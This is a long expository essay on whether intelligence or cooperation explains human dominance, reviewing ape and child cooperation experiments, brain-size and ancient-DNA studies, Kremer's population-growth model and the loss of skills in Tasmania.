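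Insects can even enforce cooperation without understanding it. Honeybee workers sometimes lay their own eggs, and other workers eat most of them. Natural selection has built in this response, so no bee has to work out what would happen to the hive if every worker laid eggs.

Cooperation on a huge scale can bring numbers and biomass, but it isn't enough for control over other species. An ant colony facing a new insecticide can respond only with behaviour that its ancestors evolved, and a better response may take many generations of selection. People can invent a countermeasure to a new threat within a year and teach it to strangers, which is the advantage that Pinker describes.

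Defenders of the cooperation account can fairly answer that they never meant this kind of cooperation. Harari specifies that humans cooperate *flexibly* in large numbers, and Tomasello's joint goals require partners who know what they are both trying to do. But with this answer they concede a good deal, because individual minds are the obvious source of that flexibility.

Most workers in an ant colony are closely related and have few or no offspring of their own, so they pass on their genes mainly by helping the queen reproduce. Kin selection can therefore explain their sacrifices. Human societies had to get large numbers of unrelated people to cooperate, even though they had children of their own to feed. The example of ants doesn't show how this could happen, or whether intelligence alone would be enough.

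### Necessary and sufficient causes

Unlike ants, octopuses are highly intelligent and have arms that can handle objects, but most live alone and die within a few years. They have no more control over the planet than ants do, so neither intelligence nor cooperation seems sufficient for dominance by itself. If human dominance required both, asking which one caused it is like asking whether the fuel or the oxygen caused a fire. The question makes sense only if one was already present, in which case the one that came later can reasonably be called the cause.

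Chimpanzees already live in groups, use tools and understand something of what others want. The useful question is therefore what had to be added to an ape of this kind. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took up the subject with Yudkowsky in a later exchange, thinks the additions were fairly small. He lists three differences between humans and chimpanzees:

- Humans have bigger brains.
- They have a range of small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, which make them much better at learning from others.
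- They grow up in a rich culture.

Ngo doubts that the basic way the brain works changed much between chimpanzees and humans, because their brains are so similar and the two species diverged so recently. In his view, chimpanzees have a reasonably general intelligence but didn't evolve to apply it to technology, because they had no accumulating culture that would have made technical skill useful. He predicts that chimpanzees with human motivation and attention, raised in a human culture, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery.

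He also thinks that cultural accumulation is very sensitive to how accurately learners copy. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a ten-step technique passes from one teacher to one pupil in each generation. If pupils get each step right 90% of the time, they learn the whole technique correctly about 35% of the time, and the chance that it survives ten generations intact is less than one in 30,000. If they get each step right 99% of the time, its chance of surviving ten generations is about 37%. A modest improvement in attention could thus allow a species that keeps losing techniques to start building on them.

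But the same arithmetic applies to reasoning. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's argument, pointed out that a mind that makes fewer errors per step can carry out much longer chains of thought. Someone who gets 99% of steps right will complete a hundred-step plan 37% of the time, while someone who gets 90% right will almost never complete it. Small differences in either copying or thinking can therefore have large effects, so the size of the human advantage doesn't show which one produced it.

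Ngo's list is close to Laland and Seed's conclusion that human cognition is superior because of many strong abilities, not a single trait. It fits the comparative evidence better than the claim that clever animals simply invent cooperation, because it explains why an intelligent ape might have little use for its intelligence. The list is hard to test as a whole, because nobody can give a chimpanzee a human infant's interests. Few chimpanzees have been raised in human families, as Washoe was, who learned some signs, and researchers may have interpreted their behavior generously. Parts of the list are easier to check. If Ngo is right that motivation and attention matter so much, young children should differ from apes far more in learning from and working with others than in reasoning about objects.

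## What experiments with apes and children show

When two chimpanzees fail at a task that two young children manage, the chimpanzees may be unable to form a joint goal, as Tomasello's theory mainly predicts, or they may not want to share the work or the reward, as temperament theories predict. To test for joint goals, researchers look for behaviour that makes more sense in someone acting with a partner than in someone using one, such as calling back a partner who stops or giving up part of a reward because the partner helped to earn it. To test for unwillingness, they change the partner or the layout of the food and see whether cooperation improves.

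### When a partner stops

If a partner stops helping, someone who only wants the result will look for another way to get it, but someone with a joint goal should try to bring the partner back. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, used this difference to compare 32 German children, half aged 18 months and half 24 months, with three young, human-raised chimpanzees. The partner was always an adult human, and every task needed two participants. In one, either the partner or the child held up a cylinder while the other reached in for a toy. In another, each had to pull one end of a long tube to open it. The chimpanzees did versions of these tasks for food. The other two tasks were games without a prize, such as bouncing a wooden block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless someone held each side. Partway through, the adult stopped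 for 15 seconds and only watched.

Every child communicated with the adult at least once during these pauses, for example by pointing at the cylinder or pushing a dropped handle back towards him. On average, the children did so in about 60% of the pauses. The chimpanzees never did so in any of their 22 pauses. They tried to manage alone in 11, lost interest in the goal in 8, and waited in 3. They also ignored the trampoline game, although they worked well for food.

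After getting a toy out, 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put it back in, which suggests that they wanted the activity to continue. Pointing at a dropped handle is weaker evidence of this, because a toddler who does so may only be using the adult to get the toy.

Three animals are a very small sample, and the children had a partner of their own species while the chimpanzees didn't. Warneken and colleagues couldn't track the chimpanzees' glances reliably, so they may have missed subtle signals. In other studies, though, the same three chimpanzees had handed objects to people or taken people's hands when they couldn't open a container, so they knew how to ask for help. The children's success depended on having an adult partner. In an earlier study that paired toddlers with each other, children under two and a half almost never responded to a disruption with a gesture or command.

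*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* calls the later evidence on apes mixed and cites several studies in which chimpanzees gestured to bring back a partner. In the oldest case, from 1937, a researcher named Crawford gave pairs of chimpanzees a box of food too heavy for one to pull. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) learn to act with other individuals* explains that they cooperated only after he had taught each of them to pull when given a spoken cue. Later they pulled without the cue, and some began to touch a partner who held back. The two that did this had been through hundreds of trials, according to *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, so they may have learned only that a nudge brings food.

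Games are a better test because there is no food to ask for. MacLean and Hare (2013), in *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos*, found that bonobos and chimpanzees would pass a ball back and forth with a human and try to restart the game when it stopped. When the partner was another ape, they preferred to play with the object alone. This makes it less likely that having a human partner put Warneken's chimpanzees at a disadvantage. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* describes a tug of war over a garden hose, in which the apes had to hold back their strength so that the weaker human could keep playing. The experimenter then let go, and the researchers watched for an ape to signal or hand back the hose. As the title indicates, they regard their results as only potential evidence.

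Raphaela Heesen and colleagues reported in 2020 that bonobos usually resumed an activity after an interruption, and more often when it was social than when it was solitary. This could be because they felt committed to their partners, or because grooming with a companion is more enjoyable than whatever a bonobo does alone. Tomasello thinks that grooming requires two animals to take turns but not to attend to anything together, so he need not count it as a joint goal.

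Evidence now indicates that apes sometimes try to re-engage a partner who has stopped taking part, though less readily than toddlers do, and mostly with human partners or after long practice. Nobody has yet shown that they are appealing to a shared goal when they do this.

### Dividing the reward

People who have worked together usually feel that each is owed a share. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, tested when this feeling appears. Two children pulled on a rope together to bring four toys within reach, but the apparatus gave three to one child and one to the other. The child with three could make the split equal by handing one over. For comparison, other pairs worked side by side on separate ropes, or found the toys already divided three to one when they came in.

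Three-year-olds evened out the toys more often after joint work than in either comparison condition. They might have done so to keep their partner willing to pull next time, so in a further experiment the children knew there wouldn't be a next time. Nine of 12 pairs shared equally after pulling together, compared with three of 12 after working side by side. Two-year-olds shared more after joint work in one experiment but not in another.

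The researchers gave 12 chimpanzees a similar task with grapes, in which one grape dropped onto a see-saw between the two animals. They tested each chimpanzee with two partners and made generosity easier step by step:

- When the lucky chimpanzee could take the fallen grape, push it across or leave it, it never pushed it across. In 63% of trials the partner grabbed the grape first.
- When the partner couldn't reach the grape, the lucky chimpanzee took it in 98% of trials.
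- When the lucky chimpanzee couldn't get the grape itself, it passed it on in 17% of trials.

Whether the two had worked together made no difference in any of these versions. The 17% is the most informative figure, since greed can't explain why a chimpanzee would withhold a grape it couldn't eat. Either it didn't care whether the partner got anything or it didn't understand the device. Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash* reports a dispute over this. Hamann replies that the chimpanzees understood the device thoroughly. In training they had often tipped food into the next room when they could then walk round and eat it. *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way* (Melis, Schneider and Tomasello, 2011) also found that working together made no difference to how chimpanzees shared.

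Some researchers who watch wild chimpanzees believe that hunters divide meat according to who contributed to the kill. Others think that the owner of a carcass gives up some meat because beggars harass him. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a critical review of Tomasello's theory, criticizes the theory's supporters for citing only the studies that favour the harassment explanation.

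The result with children is solid, but it may not come from an inherited sense of partnership. By the age of three, a child in a German kindergarten has heard a lot about sharing. If adults teach that people who work together should share equally, the experiment may have measured how well children had learned a local norm. The anthropologist Kim Hill, who called the result very important, told Science News that present-day foragers often share by exchanging different goods and services, such as berries for firewood. A theory of human sharing therefore has to explain more than equal shares after a joint task.

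### Telling a partner what he needs to know

*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment that Duguid and colleagues based on the stag hunt. Two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. They could get the bananas only together, and a door locked behind either one that left its raisins. Almost every time, one chimpanzee simply set off and the other followed. They succeeded much less often when the experimenters put up a barrier that made it hard for them to see each other. A sound or a gesture over the barrier would have helped, but neither chimpanzee ever made one before leaving its raisins, whereas children in the same situation often did.

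Fear of the partner does not easily explain the chimpanzees' silence here, because both stood to gain and nothing prevented them from calling. They may not have realised that their partner lacked information. They may also have gambled because the raisins were worth little to them, as Tomasello and his colleagues suppose chimpanzees do when they hunt monkeys.

Experiments on pointing test more directly whether apes inform others. Nautilus' *Cooperation Is What Makes Us Human*, a profile of Tomasello, describes one in which a person points to the bucket that hides food. 12-month-old children go to the right bucket, while chimpanzees choose at random. Tomasello thinks this is because chimpanzees don't expect anyone to tell them something useful. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* counters that apes who grew up with a lot of human communication do much better,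 and that others can learn to follow a point after about a dozen exposures.

In 2025 Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos also point for a partner's benefit, or at least with the partner's knowledge in mind. They pointed to hidden food more often when the human who could fetch it hadn't seen where it was. Tauzin (2025) objects in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that the bonobos had already learned in training that a person who watched the hiding would hand over the food without any pointing, so they could have learned when pointing was unnecessary without thinking about what anyone knew. The objection is fair, although a bonobo following such a rule would still have to notice who had seen what. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to test the bonobos in a situation their training hadn't covered.

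Wild apes may be better than captive ones at informing others. Chimpanzees are more likely to give alarm calls when others haven't noticed a threat. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* reports a field experiment in which chimpanzees informed each other of a threat more effectively than bonobos did. It attributes the difference to chimpanzees' greater motivation to warn others, since the two species didn't seem to differ in social understanding. If so, bonobos were less willing to help in this way despite being more tolerant, and willingness to help can't be a single trait that they have more of.

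### Tolerant and intolerant partners

The best evidence that temperament limits cooperation comes from experiments in which two apes have to pull a rope at the same time to get food. The food sits on a board out of reach, and the rope is threaded through loops so that both ends run into the apes' room. If an ape pulls only one end, the rope slides out without moving the board.

Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), in *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees*, first checked which pairs of chimpanzees would eat side by side. Pairs that shared food easily also tended to solve the rope task without training, while the others seldom did. Some chimpanzees that had succeeded stopped cooperating when they got a less tolerant partner, even when the food was in separate portions. They can't have forgotten how the rope worked, so the change of partner must have been the cause.

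Tolerant chimpanzees also knew when they needed help. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzee cooperators* (2006) describes a second experiment in which they could let a partner into the room. They did so mainly when they couldn't do the task alone, and they came to prefer the more skilful of two candidates. This takes some understanding of the partner's role, but they may have chosen partners the way a person chooses the better of two tools.

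*Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task* (Hare, Melis and colleagues, 2007) compared 20 bonobos from a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 32 chimpanzees from a sanctuary in Uganda. Wild chimpanzees hunt in groups, and bonobos had not been seen doing so. If practice at joint hunting mattered most, the chimpanzees should have done better on the task.

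| Test | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which both partners ate, out of six | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The same, with all the food in one dish, out of four | 2.4 | 1 |
| Pairs that solved the rope task at least once, with food in two dishes | 4 of 8 | 11 of 16 |
| Share of the food that one partner took after joint pulling, with one dish | 50–68% | 93–100% |

Chimpanzees and bonobos cooperated about equally well when the food was in two dishes. When a few pieces were in a single dish, bonobos cooperated more often, although five of the six chimpanzee pairs had much more experience with the task. Hare and colleagues suggest that a subordinate chimpanzee who keeps getting nothing stops cooperating. The chimpanzees seem to have been unwilling rather than unable, since the same animals cooperated when each could expect some food.

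A weakness of the comparison is that each species came from a single sanctuary. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated it with other groups. Their bonobos and chimpanzees were about equally tolerant, yet bonobos again kept cooperating better when one partner could take everything. This supports the difference between the species but not the original explanation for it. Nolte and colleagues suggest that bonobos may pay more attention to social cues, such as a partner's eyes. They add that ruling out ordinary variation between groups would require comparing several groups of each species.

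### Apes that choose their partners

In most rope experiments, the researchers decided who worked with whom. Chimpanzees in the forest can walk away from a bully, and Suchak, Eppley and colleagues (2014), in *Ape duos and trios*, gave a captive group of 11 the same freedom by giving the whole group access to a baited tray. One or two chimpanzees had to remove a barrier while another pulled the tray. Without any training, they solved the task 3,565 times and became more efficient over time.

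*Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a parrot study that reviews earlier work with chimpanzees, reports that ten of the 11 chimpanzees in one group took part. They preferred to work with close kin and animals of similar rank. High-ranking chimpanzees didn't monopolise the apparatus, attempts to steal were fairly rare, and competition declined over time. A newly formed group of 15 did less well, but still far better than most earlier studies would have suggested.

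In a 2016 paper, Suchak and colleagues asked how the group of 11 dealt with free riders, and found that cooperation was at least five times as common as competition. Victims of theft protested, workers avoided partners who stole, and sometimes a dominant chimpanzee intervened against a thief. People in a band respond to free riders in similar ways. These findings weaken the claim that chimpanzees cooperate only when experimenters have removed every reason to compete. But they don't establish that the chimpanzees had joint goals, because an animal could learn that the tray moves when somebody stands at the barrier. It's also unclear whether a dominant who chases off a thief is enforcing a norm, since he may want to show his rank or defend an ally.

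Bonobos sometimes cooperate outside their own group. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) followed two neighbouring groups of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and saw members of different groups groom each other, share food and form alliances. Chimpanzees usually treat their neighbours as enemies, so tolerance of outsiders must have evolved at least once without language, norms or institutions. But the bonobos in both groups met often and knew each other, so this wasn't cooperation among strangers.

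### Preferring to work together

Tolerance removes an obstacle to cooperation, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to seek a partner. *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate* (Rekers, Haun and Tomasello, 2011) found that children chose to work with a partner when they could have got the reward alone, while chimpanzees showed no such preference. In Nautilus, Melis describes the chimpanzees' attitude as trying to do the job alone first and cooperating only if that fails.

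"Willingness" can mean tolerating a partner or wanting one. A chimpanzee may be calm enough to eat beside a partner without wanting one. Evidence that chimpanzees lack the wish for a partner supports Tomasello, even though it concerns motivation, because he counts that wish as part of shared intentionality. It also supports Ngo's view that small changes in what apes care about made a large difference.

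### Disputes over method

Captivity can bias results in either direction. Apes in zoos and sanctuaries don't have to find food together, so they may need partners less than wild apes do. Some have also had unusual childhoods, and long contact with people seems to make them better at following human gestures. Field studies avoid these problems but give researchers less control. When wild chimpanzees surround a monkey, observers can't tell whether each has taken on a role or has simply run to where the monkey is likely to break out. Tomasello prefers the second, simpler explanation and points out that few researchers credit wolves and lions with joint plans when they hunt in a similar way.

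Food is another difficulty, because chimpanzees compete over it. Around 2000, Tomasello's group used this competition to get much better results from chimpanzees. When a subordinate could see food that a dominant couldn't, it went for that food, which suggested that it understood what its rival saw. Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees use their social intelligence mainly to compete. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* contradicts this. In that experiment, apes let a partner see their choices when they needed his cooperation and hid them when they were competing, and they did particularly well in the cooperative version. The study suggests that apes failed earlier cooperative tests because those relied on altruistic communication, in which somebody shares information without gaining anything, so apes may well understand a partner who has something to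 gain.

Tests of helping can also give a false impression of kindness. Nautilus reports that eight of nine chimpanzees pulled a chain that let another chimpanzee through to some fruit. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* says that such help almost disappears when the other animal doesn't draw attention to its need. It also describes a control by Tennie and colleagues in which pulling a peg blocked the other chimpanzee's access to food. The chimpanzees acted much the same whether they were helping or hindering, so at least some apparent helpers were probably just interested in the peg. Results on food sharing are also mixed. Krupenye (2018), in *Bonobos voluntarily hand food to others*, found generosity in bonobos where other tests had found none.

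Most of the children in these studies came from a few rich Western countries, which is another problem. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a 2021 study in which Bard and colleagues examined joint attention in human and chimpanzee infants, in three settings for each species. The infants' behaviour varied a good deal with the setting, and the two species overlapped. Many researchers treat smiling while looking back and forth between an object and a partner as the mark of joint attention, but it wasn't common to all the human groups.

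This is a serious problem for anyone who treats German toddlers as representative of all humans. It is less of a problem for Tomasello's theory than the review implies, because Bard and colleagues counted any engagement with another person about an object as joint attention. An infant can do that without knowing that the other person is attending to the object too. However, if smiles and glances are poor evidence of this knowledge in children, we can't conclude that chimpanzees lack it because they smile and glance less.

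### Why apes have no institutions

Tomasello's reply to all the evidence for continuity is that apes with these capacities ought to have produced something like human culture.

The reply works well against the boldest claims, which credit chimpanzees with everything the theory ascribes to people, including conventions, norms and cooperative communication. If chimpanzees had all of these, it would be very odd that they have developed nothing like a village council after millions of years, and anyone who makes such claims needs to explain why.

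Apes' lack of institutions is weak evidence against the more modest claim that they sometimes form joint goals. On Tomasello's timeline, early humans were foraging with joint goals by about 400,000 years ago, but the first cultural groups appeared about 250,000 years later. If people could have joint goals for that long without institutions, apes could too. His theory also offers a reason why apes with joint goals might not develop institutions, since a chimpanzee that can feed itself on figs doesn't depend on partners as early humans did.

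The review that criticises his theory argues only that the abilities evolved gradually, not that apes understand joint action as well as people do. Defenders of this view still have to explain what was added in humans and why it had such large effects. Accurate copying and language remain the obvious candidates.

### Separating cognition from temperament

A good experiment would vary the partner's tolerance and the need for communication independently. The rope task mostly varies tolerance, because both apes can see everything they need to. The stag hunt with a barrier varies what the partners know. Combining the two tasks gives four situations, and the two explanations in their pure forms predict different results for them.

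| Situation | If only temperament limits apes | If only cognition limits apes |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant partner who can see what to do | Success | Success |
| Tolerant partner who has to be told | Success | Failure |
| Intolerant partner who can see what to do | Failure | Success |
| Intolerant partner who has to be told | Failure | Failure |

Existing experiments cover parts of this table. Chimpanzees that understood how the rope worked stopped pulling when paired with intolerant partners, which a purely cognitive explanation can't account for. Chimpanzees also failed to call across the barrier when both partners would have gained, which is evidence against a purely temperamental explanation. That evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had used only pairs already known to be tolerant. Chimpanzees are probably limited by both cognition and temperament.

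*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* discusses a more precise version of the test. An ape's partner would temporarily stop taking part, and the researchers would vary whether the two had worked together successfully before and whether the partner knew what to do. An ape that wants only the food should beg from whoever is nearest. An ape that remembers doing the job together with its partner should try harder to bring that partner back, and should show the partner what to do if the partner doesn't already know.

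Success in such a test would not explain the wish for company. To test for that wish separately, researchers could let highly tolerant apes choose between working alone and working together, with the same reward and no fear of theft either way. If bonobos that eat calmly from one dish still showed no preference, becoming gentler would not have been enough to make our ancestors seek out partners. Researchers would also have to offer the same choice to children from many societies, including some where adults rarely play with toddlers, before they could call a preference for working together human nature.

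## Human power since the last ice age, with little change in brains

Experiments with apes and children compare present-day species. The historical record offers another test, because human power has grown enormously while human brains have changed little. People had brains of roughly modern size about 300,000 years ago, but they began farming only after the last ice age, in the Holocene, the warm and stable period that started about 11,700 years ago. Nearly all the growth in their numbers, energy use and output has come since then, so something other than better brains seems to have driven it.

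*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that people made very little technical progress for tens of thousands of years after their brains became modern, even on the controversial view that this happened only 40,000 years ago rather than 300,000. Draft animals, metalworking, writing and cities all date from the last 10,000 years.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

| | About 10,000 BC | AD 1 | 1800 | Today |
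|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4 million | 170 million | 900 million | 8.2 billion |
| Energy use per year, in exajoules | 0.02 | 2.5 | 20 | 650 |
| Output per year, in billions of 1990 dollars | 0.4 | 18.5 | 175 | 90,000 |

The two earliest population figures come from the economist Michael Kremer, as Equitable Growth reports them. His estimates of 720 million for 1750 and 1.2 billion for 1850 fit the figure for 1800. The early energy figures are rough and assume that, including food, foragers used about 6 gigajoules per person a year and people in the ancient world about 15. These amounts are close to estimates for such societies by Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy. The later energy figures leave out food, and including it would raise them by less than a fifth.

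The output figures come from the economist J. Bradford De Long, with growth of about 3% a year added for the years since 2000. They depend partly on the population figures because, as Hanson (2000) explains, De Long had no direct data for most of history and filled the gap with a relationship he had observed in data from 1850 to 1950. Hanson also warns that the usual population estimates before 10,000 BC come from a single author who cited no sources, so any claim about growth over a million years is weakly supported.

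Since 10,000 BC, population has increased about 2,000-fold and output more than 200,000-fold. The growth is huge even if the early figures are wrong by a factor of three. Output has grown by about the same factor since 1800 as it did between 10,000 BC and 1800.

The table leaves out some earlier human achievements. By 10,000 BC people had reached every continent except Antarctica, and many large animals had died out in Australia and the Americas after people arrived, though researchers disagree about how much climate contributed. But there were only about ten times as many people then as there are chimpanzees today, and now there are 20,000 times as many.

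### Did brains stay the same?

Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. The brains in the oldest skulls were within today's size range but were longer and less rounded. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), the modern shape appeared between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The range is wide partly because four of the skulls are 115,000 to 120,000 years old and the next oldest is 36,000. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* suggests that how the brain works may have changed along with its shape. If so, the gap between modern brains and farming could be as short as 23,000 years, but that is still a long time for a better brain to have so little effect.

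Some researchers think brains have since become smaller. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, looked for turning points in the sizes of 987 skulls from the past 10 million years and found that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could manage with smaller brains because they could rely on what others knew. They compared this with ants, whose brains differ in size depending on how a colony divides its work.

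Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, object that the skulls are too unevenly spread over time. Of the 987 skulls, 578 date from the most recent 100 years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most. Those 23 come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Complex societies arose at different times in different places, so even if they did make brains shrink, there should be no common turning point. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls by century, found no turning point, and concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

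DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, reply that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. After adding some skulls and removing a questionable collection, they found that brain size averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres before the Holocene and, weighting each continent by its population, about 1,330 today. They also list 19 earlier studies that reported decreases averaging 8.5%.

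DeSilva and colleagues are probably right that brains shrank, because failing to find a turning point in sparse data is weak evidence that nothing changed. Their date of 3,000 years ago is less secure, and so is their explanation, since people's bodies also became smaller during the Holocene and smaller bodies usually have smaller brains. But the argument about human power requires only that brains didn't grow, and neither side thinks they did. Brain size is also a poor guide to power. The same paper gives an average of 1,459 cubic centimetres for Neanderthals, almost the same as for *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene.

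### Recent selection in ancient DNA

Natural selection could have improved people's reasoning without enlarging their brains. Geneticists can look for this in ancient DNA by calculating a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. They can then see whether the score rose or fell over thousands of years.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked genetic scores in DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years. The score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years. Scores for years of schooling and household income also rose. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

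A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the genetic score implies a much smaller rise in intelligence. If the score correlated at 0.3 with test results, for example, the predicted increase would be 0.22 standard deviations, or about three IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger, because such scores miss many relevant variants. But the prediction assumes that the variants in the score had the same effects on Bronze Age farmers as on people who have been to school.

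Akbari and colleagues themselves caution that intelligence tests and schooling would have meant nothing in societies without writing, and that the variants involved overlap heavily with those that reduce traits linked to type 2 diabetes. Selection may therefore have acted on metabolism, and any effect on thinking may have been a by-product.

Migration can also produce false signals of selection. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how geneticists reported selection on height, then learned in 2019 that differences in ancestry explained all or nearly all of the signal. Akbari and colleagues correct for ancestry, which removes their own signal for height. They also repeated the schooling analysis with genetic effects measured in East Asia, and with effects measured within families, where ancestry can't bias the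 estimates. Both results were in the same direction as the original, though the family evidence was weak.

Outside experts remain divided. The geneticist Iain Mathieson told The New York Times (2026) that he was "less convinced" by the evidence for selection on traits that depend on many genes. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks explains that a genetic score based on living people may be unreliable for ancient ones, because it relies on variants that people tend to inherit together today but may not have inherited together in the past.

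Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also found a rising score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient people, but no change in a set of variants related to language. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill improves gene* found no evidence of selection over the past 15,000 years on variants associated with dyslexia.

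The timing is a better reason to doubt that selection explains the growth of human power. In Akbari and colleagues' data, the scores for intelligence, schooling and income rose mostly before 2,000 years ago. Since then, world population has grown almost 50-fold and output nearly 5,000-fold. The growth of human power may also have sped up selection. Hawks thinks selection sped up because farming created new conditions and because a population a hundred times larger produced a hundred times as many useful mutations.

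### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population growth and technological change*, showed how growth could accelerate even if people's abilities never changed. The model assumes that more people produce more ideas and that population can grow only as fast as better technology allows (Collins 2013, *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*).

Let *L* be the population and *A* the level of technology. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then

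*y* = *A*/*L*^*a*,

where *a* is between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly crowding reduces output. Whenever people have more than they need to survive, more of their children live, and the population grows until *y* falls back to subsistence. The population that a given technology can support is therefore

*L* = (*A*/*y*)^(1/*a*).

If *a* is 0.5, doubling *A* lets the land support four times as many people at the same income per person. Because *y* always returns to the same level, population grows 1/*a* times as fast as technology.

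One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. Technology then grows at the rate *gL*, where *g* stands for how inventive each person is. Putting the two parts together gives

growth rate of *L* = (*g*/*a*) × *L*.

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so the doubling time halves whenever the population doubles, instead of staying the same as in ordinary exponential growth. Kremer's population figures allow a rough check.

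| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |

Population growth speeds up as population rises, but not steadily. It was slower in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before, although the population was more than three times as large. Since the 1960s, growth has slowed even though population has kept rising, as people in richer countries have had fewer children. Kremer's full model allows for this.

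Many things besides population increased over this period, so a better test compares places that had no contact with each other. When the ice melted, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. Kremer reasoned that larger areas would have started with more people, so their technology should have improved faster and supported a denser population. By 1500 there were about 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia and Tasmania. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died more than 4,000 years ago.

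The order is as Kremer predicted, and it would stay the same even if, as some historians think, the Americas had several times as many people as he assumed. But there are only five cases, and the landmasses differ in ways other than size. The Old World had more large animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert.

Kremer's model also can't separate technology from cooperation. *A* includes anything that gets more out of the land, so it rises with a better plough or with a rule that makes every household help dig ditches.

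### What happened in Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and its population was about 4,000 by the 18th century, according to an article by Michael Balter quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Matt Crenson writes in *Scientists can’t decide if shoulders of giants were broader or just better* that Tasmanians made bone tools, nets and warm clothing 8,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had no bone tools or sewn clothes.

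In 2004 Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky or clever learners do better. With more learners, there is a greater chance that someone will surpass the teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577),

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill stays level when *N* equals e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly simple skill with α/β = 7, this is about 620 people. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it is about 4,600. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep making simple spears indefinitely while it slowly lost the ability to make good winter clothes, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

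The model has many critics. Vaesen and his coauthors (2016) dispute the general claim that population size drives cultural complexity, arguing that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions about learning. For instance, if children learn mostly from their parents, they gain little from an outstanding craftsman elsewhere on the island. The anthropologist Dwight Read found that foragers' toolkits depend more on how risky their environment is than on population size. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them, though this is a less convincing explanation for the loss of warm clothing, since the island is cold.

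In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd found better support among ten island societies in the Pacific, where larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Contact with other islands seemed to help too. This matters for the cooperation account because people learn from their neighbours much more easily if they don't have to fear them. But with so few islands, it is hard to rule out that other differences between them explain the result, and one case like Tasmania isn't enough to establish how large a population a skill needs.

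### A stable climate

Population growth can't easily explain why farming began when it did. A hundred people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would become 4 million in less than 1,100 years, so foragers could have filled the land many times over during the ice age. In 2001 Richerson, Boyd and the archaeologist Robert Bettinger used this kind of reasoning to argue that the ice-age climate delayed farming. The climate was dry and could change sharply within a few decades, so people who came to depend on a crop could have lost it within a lifetime. The air also held much less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow.

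When the climate became warmer and steadier, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years. Richerson and his coauthors argue that farming then became almost unavoidable, because farmers could feed more people on the same land and so displaced or absorbed foragers.

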